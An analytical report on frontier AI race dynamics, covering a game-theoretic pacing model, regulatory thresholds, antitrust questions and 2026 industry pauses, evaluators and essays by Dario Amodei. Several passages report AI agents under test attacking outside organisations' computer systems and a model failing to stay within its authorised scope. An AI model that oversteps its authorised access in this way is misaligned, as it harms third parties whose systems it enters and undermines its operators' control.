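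They also see little reason for countries to compete by weakening safety rules, because a country that regulates AI badly mostly suffers the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. The argument fits a faulty medical system quite well, but it is weaker when an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, because the damage can easily cross borders. When the essay appeared in 2025, they saw no clear sign that rivalry was slowing regulation. That view became harder to maintain a year later, when the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, although unfinished standards explain much of the delay.

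Much of the disagreement is about how much warning would come before a disaster. If the smaller serious failures come first, regulators can learn from them, as they did with steamboats. But if a very large failure could come early, rules have to be in place before anyone can prove they are necessary, and that is when companies can most easily oppose them.

### Do the rules protect the leaders?

A rule that applies to every developer can cost small ones a larger share of their revenue. If complying costs each company $10 million a year, one with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05 percent of it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 10 percent. Large developers might therefore welcome strict rules to keep small ones out.

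New York and California avoid much of this by exempting companies below $500 million in revenue. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, which the exemption would leave uncovered. The European threshold depends on computing power instead, so it covers a small company with a very large model but may miss a model that reaches the same abilities with less computation.

Narayanan and Kapoor object most to rules that restrict who may build or obtain powerful AI, because such rules would concentrate the market. They fear concentration more than accidents. If one company's agent ran almost every consumer device, a single error could destroy data everywhere. In most of the race models, however, concentration tends to reduce risk, since fewer competitors usually means less pressure to hurry. If a government licensed only three developers, they might feel less pressure to hurry, but the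 winner might be more dangerous.

Large companies don't always want rules, however. GM was the biggest car maker of its day, and the association it dominated helped stop a seat belt standard. Whether an incumbent gains from a rule depends on what the rule requires beyond what the company already does. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework requires little change from developers that wrote one years ago, so it gives them only a small advantage over newcomers and slows their race with each other only slightly. A mandatory two-month test would burden the leaders more, and their reaction to it would be a better guide to whether they want common rules.

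## Whether rivals slow down of their own accord

None of the laws described above limits the speed of AI development, so a company that wants more time for safety has to slow down voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would do so. In their model, unlike most of the earlier race models, the companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, so each can decide whether to hold back based on whether its rival does.

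### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year. Improvements in safety research and institutions raise the safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle without danger. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, below 1, so a firm that keeps racing eventually passes it.

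There is no danger until one of the firms passes the threshold. After that, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. The firms ignore harm to everyone else, though Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took that harm into account.

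In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ per year. Suppose two level firms are exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but they live with the hazard. If both pace, which here means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no hazard. Both are better off pacing when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

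If *g* is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, this limit is 0.1, or roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster in a year.

Above that limit, joint pacing is also stable. If one firm broke away, its rival would immediately start racing too, so the firm would gain no lead and would only bring back the danger. But racing can be stable too, so the firms may race even when both prefer pacing.

Suppose the hazard is 0.15. If both firms pace for a month instead of racing, they avoid 1.25 percentage points of hazard. Each ends up half a month behind where it would have been, which lowers its later profits by about 0.8 percent, so the month is worthwhile. If a leader paces for a month while its rival races, the leader avoids the same hazard but loses about 2.1 percent of its later profits, because the rival does not slow down too. A firm that is level with a racing rival avoids no hazard by slowing down, since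 the rival's system creates the danger anyway. Racing stops being stable only when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 here.

The table below shows each firm's expected earnings, in multiples of its current annual profit, at an invented discount rate of 30 percent a year.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
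| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A public call to slow down could therefore matter even if making it requires no sacrifice, because it might convince each firm that its rival will slow down. In the top row, the call would achieve nothing, since each firm would gain by racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow down.

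Fiercer competition for customers widens this middle range. If β rises to 0.45, racing together hardly raises either firm's profits, and both prefer joint pacing once the hazard exceeds 0.025. The upper limit stays at 0.25, so between these two values the firms may still race even though both would prefer joint pacing.

Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and racing is no longer stable for two firms facing a hazard of 0.15. Money for safety research could thus reduce the danger both directly and by making restraint worthwhile. But if the hazard grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

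Restraint also has to start early enough, because firms that have already passed the threshold stay in danger during a pause until safety catches up with their existing systems. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms in the example pause only if they are less than about half a year of full-speed work past the threshold. Safety then takes up to a year to catch up. If they are further past the threshold, they keep racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

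### Why secrecy matters more in a continuing race

Companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. In their example, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a three-month lead, and the rival can no longer close the gap once it notices and starts racing too.

With the same values, pacing at a hazard of 0.15 holds for lags of up to about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11 it holds for only four months, because pacing is then barely better than racing and even a small lead is enough to tempt a firm. At 0.25 or above, it holds however long the lag. Real lags can last several months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

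This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, a team that learns a rival is close is tempted to cut safety, and nobody can respond to the cut afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's firms start level and know it, so disclosure can't give them unwelcome news about who is ahead. They only learn sooner when a rival speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

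In practice, disclosure would probably both reassure rivals and tempt them to speed up. An outside evaluator could reassure them with less of that temptation by certifying that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing what its unreleased models could do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators, such as METR's staff, in the companies to shorten the reporting lag, though these evaluators would have to report faster than METR did on Anthropic.

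The model also leaves out part of the danger from secrecy. In the version with a lag, a system can cause a disaster only after its developer has released it, but the most alarming incident in 2026 involved an AI model that OpenAI hadn't released.

### The summer of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that nearly 1,400 employees signed in July, concerns AI automating and accelerating AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down later, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. One supporter commented that this would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

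The letter required almost no sacrifice from the companies, and staff of competing companies signed it together, so no employer stood out. Fear of disaster explains the letter better than concern about reputation or regulators, because employees have little to gain commercially by asking for limits on their own work. The letter could help change what companies expect of one another, but only if the executives who set the pace agree with their staff.

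That summer, AI agents under test attacked outside organisations' computer systems. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and work on its next model, Astra, and by slowing its wider development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

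The competitors are only months apart, so pausing for weeks was a greater sacrifice than signing a letter. But the pauses are weak evidence that one company's restraint leads to another's. Both companies had incidents of their own to deal with, and either might have paused even if the other had carried on. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the incidents may have raised both companies' estimates of the hazard, so that both slowed down without either copying the other. Concern for reputation would also have led them to pause, since neither could risk repeating such an incident a month later.

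Regulators may have contributed too. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation on 19 August to a motor race under a caution flag, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. He pointed to a White House plan to examine frontier models before wide release. A company that expects to wait for that examination anyway loses less by pausing to fix problems.

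OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. Its launch announcement promised paying ChatGPT users access within days, so most customers waited only briefly. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, so OpenAI mainly gave up sales to people who wanted those abilities. OpenAI had placed the model at its highest danger level for cyberattacks, so it plausibly feared serious misuse, but it may also have feared being blamed for an attack. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic had similarly put new general releases of frontier models on hold by the end of November, until it got better at detecting misuse.

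### Amodei's first essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development while safety research catches up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises its three stages: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination that includes China. Anthropic committed to the first stage whatever others did.

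Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Both governments reacted badly. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The companies gave up nothing by replying, but OpenAI did follow suit on evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, it had announced by early December that it would allow "at least some form" of them. Such evaluators expose a company to criticism and may learn its secrets, but they don't delay its next model. Anthropic showed no sign of slowing its product schedule either, and released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

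The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that evaluators will change much. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank inspectors matter because governments can punish the banks they inspect, while Amodei's plan has no such penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

Karpf's objection is strong if evaluators are meant to stop a company from doing something dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's model provides a different reason to want evaluators, because in the model rivals penalize a company by speeding up. This would work only if evaluators promptly told rivals how fast the company was moving, and Anthropic kept similar information out of METR's published findings.

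### Shelving a model and signing an accord

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a second pause. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that it covered other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Three days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

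A company that gives up a release loses sales, and its customers have a reason to try competitors. No rival visibly matched OpenAI's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI itself had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. These releases don't show how fast each company was developing its next models.

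Concern about losing customers may explain OpenAI's decision to shelve the product just as well as fear of disaster does. A business that lets an agent into its computer systems needs the agent to stay within its instructions. An agent that didn't would have been hard to sell weeks after a public scandal about agents exceeding their instructions. Competition rewards this kind of safety, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence of how the company would treat a danger its customers couldn't see.

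On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. All six joined at once, probably because signing put none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

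Political interest seems the best explanation for the accord. The companies could show that they were taking responsibility, and the president could respond to public alarm without imposing a slowdown, which he had refused to do. Some signatories may also have hoped to avoid a stricter law, although Amodei kept asking for one. The audits may still improve safety, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model they would encourage pacing only if they also let rivals see quickly when a company speeds up.

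### What has happened since October

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as a common measure of AI models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*, leading developers would agree not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. OpenAI also published its own models' scores and called on others to do the same.

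The plan closely resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which firms wait for safety whenever they reach the threshold. It would require someone to measure both capability and safety, which Fudenberg and Koh take for granted. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't track the tasks people care about, and reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. He did not say what the first limit would be, and rivals would have to trust one another's numbers. A binding limit could harm OpenAI far more than publishing past scores does.

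On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay explaining why Anthropic had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

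He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests a smaller effect. Under its assumption about how much speed matters, a six-week delay lowers a company's chance of beating two otherwise level rivals from 33 to 31 percent. The actual drop could be larger if the leading companies really are so close, or smaller because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay.

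UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related tasks, and that more than 100 other employees are following. If they stay there, this may be a larger sacrifice than the six weeks, since it keeps people away from capabilities work for longer.

The sceptical blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay for more than a month, so the November announcement partly repeated earlier news. The blog's writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress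 relative to competitors, which suggests that it expected a real disadvantage.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the second essay. Investors evidently weren't alarmed, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise isn't enough to tell whether restraint was good for business. The motive for the delay is mixed, because better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors as well as keeping a dangerous model away from criminals and hostile states.

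No rival is known to have postponed a training run in response. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed people. The lack of known postponements fits the takeoff model's finding that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that applies to all. However, by early December rivals had had only days to react publicly.

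Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to research more capable successors, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. For a company that trained such a model every four months, 14 days would be about a ninth of the cycle, and 60 to 90 days would be half to three quarters. The race models predict this gap for a company that would accept a long delay only if its rivals had to accept one too.

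Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

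If American developers slowed down, they might lose less of their lead than feared, because Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. A rival that learns from the leader's models slows down a little when the leader does, even if it doesn't choose to. This helps preserve the lead during a delay of a few months, but not during one of many years.

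### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Companies that trust one another might prefer to settle a pace openly. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, authorities or customers could treat that as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. In his first essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that nine days later the four companies faced a lawsuit alleging an illegal agreement to slow development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is another name for Musk's xAI.)

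The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies want both regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and said OpenAI had been discussing it with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

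Much of the dispute disappears once one distinguishes discussing safety from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the competition authorities said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be an antitrust problem. By analogy, companies could probably warn each other about a dangerous behaviour or a new way to steal models. The statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has invited frontier developers to bring him specific concerns. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

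The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement, because each watches the other and responds. American competition law generally allows such parallel conduct as long as the companies haven't agreed on it. But each firm holds back because it expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't, which is also how sellers can keep prices high without meeting. A court or regulator couldn't distinguish pacing from price-fixing by how companies behave towards each other, so it would have to judge whether the danger is real. A government rule would spare companies this legal risk.

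### Are the leaders protecting their position?

Calls for regulation have also raised suspicions of a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but concludes that the industry shouldn't be left to police itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's proposals would favour established companies over newcomers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Anthropic's smaller competitor Cohere, makes a similar complaint, though he too has a commercial interest in the outcome.

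A slowdown preserves the leader's position if everyone has to slow down at once, but a leader that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up. Pure self-interest would therefore lead a company in front to recommend common limits and avoid restraining itself. Much of Anthropic's conduct fits this description. The delays are the main exceptions. By Amodei's account, the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos.

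But as Bueno de Mesquita points out, a company can sincerely want a rule that binds its rivals, so its support for common limits doesn't establish its motives. The details of a proposal reveal more. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier mainly burdens the leaders, who have to wait while others catch up. Amodei's proposal of 60 to 90 days seems to work this way, which makes it harder to dismiss as protection for Anthropic. Congress could still extend the wait to smaller developers, and Anthropic's response to that change would be better evidence of its motives than either essay.
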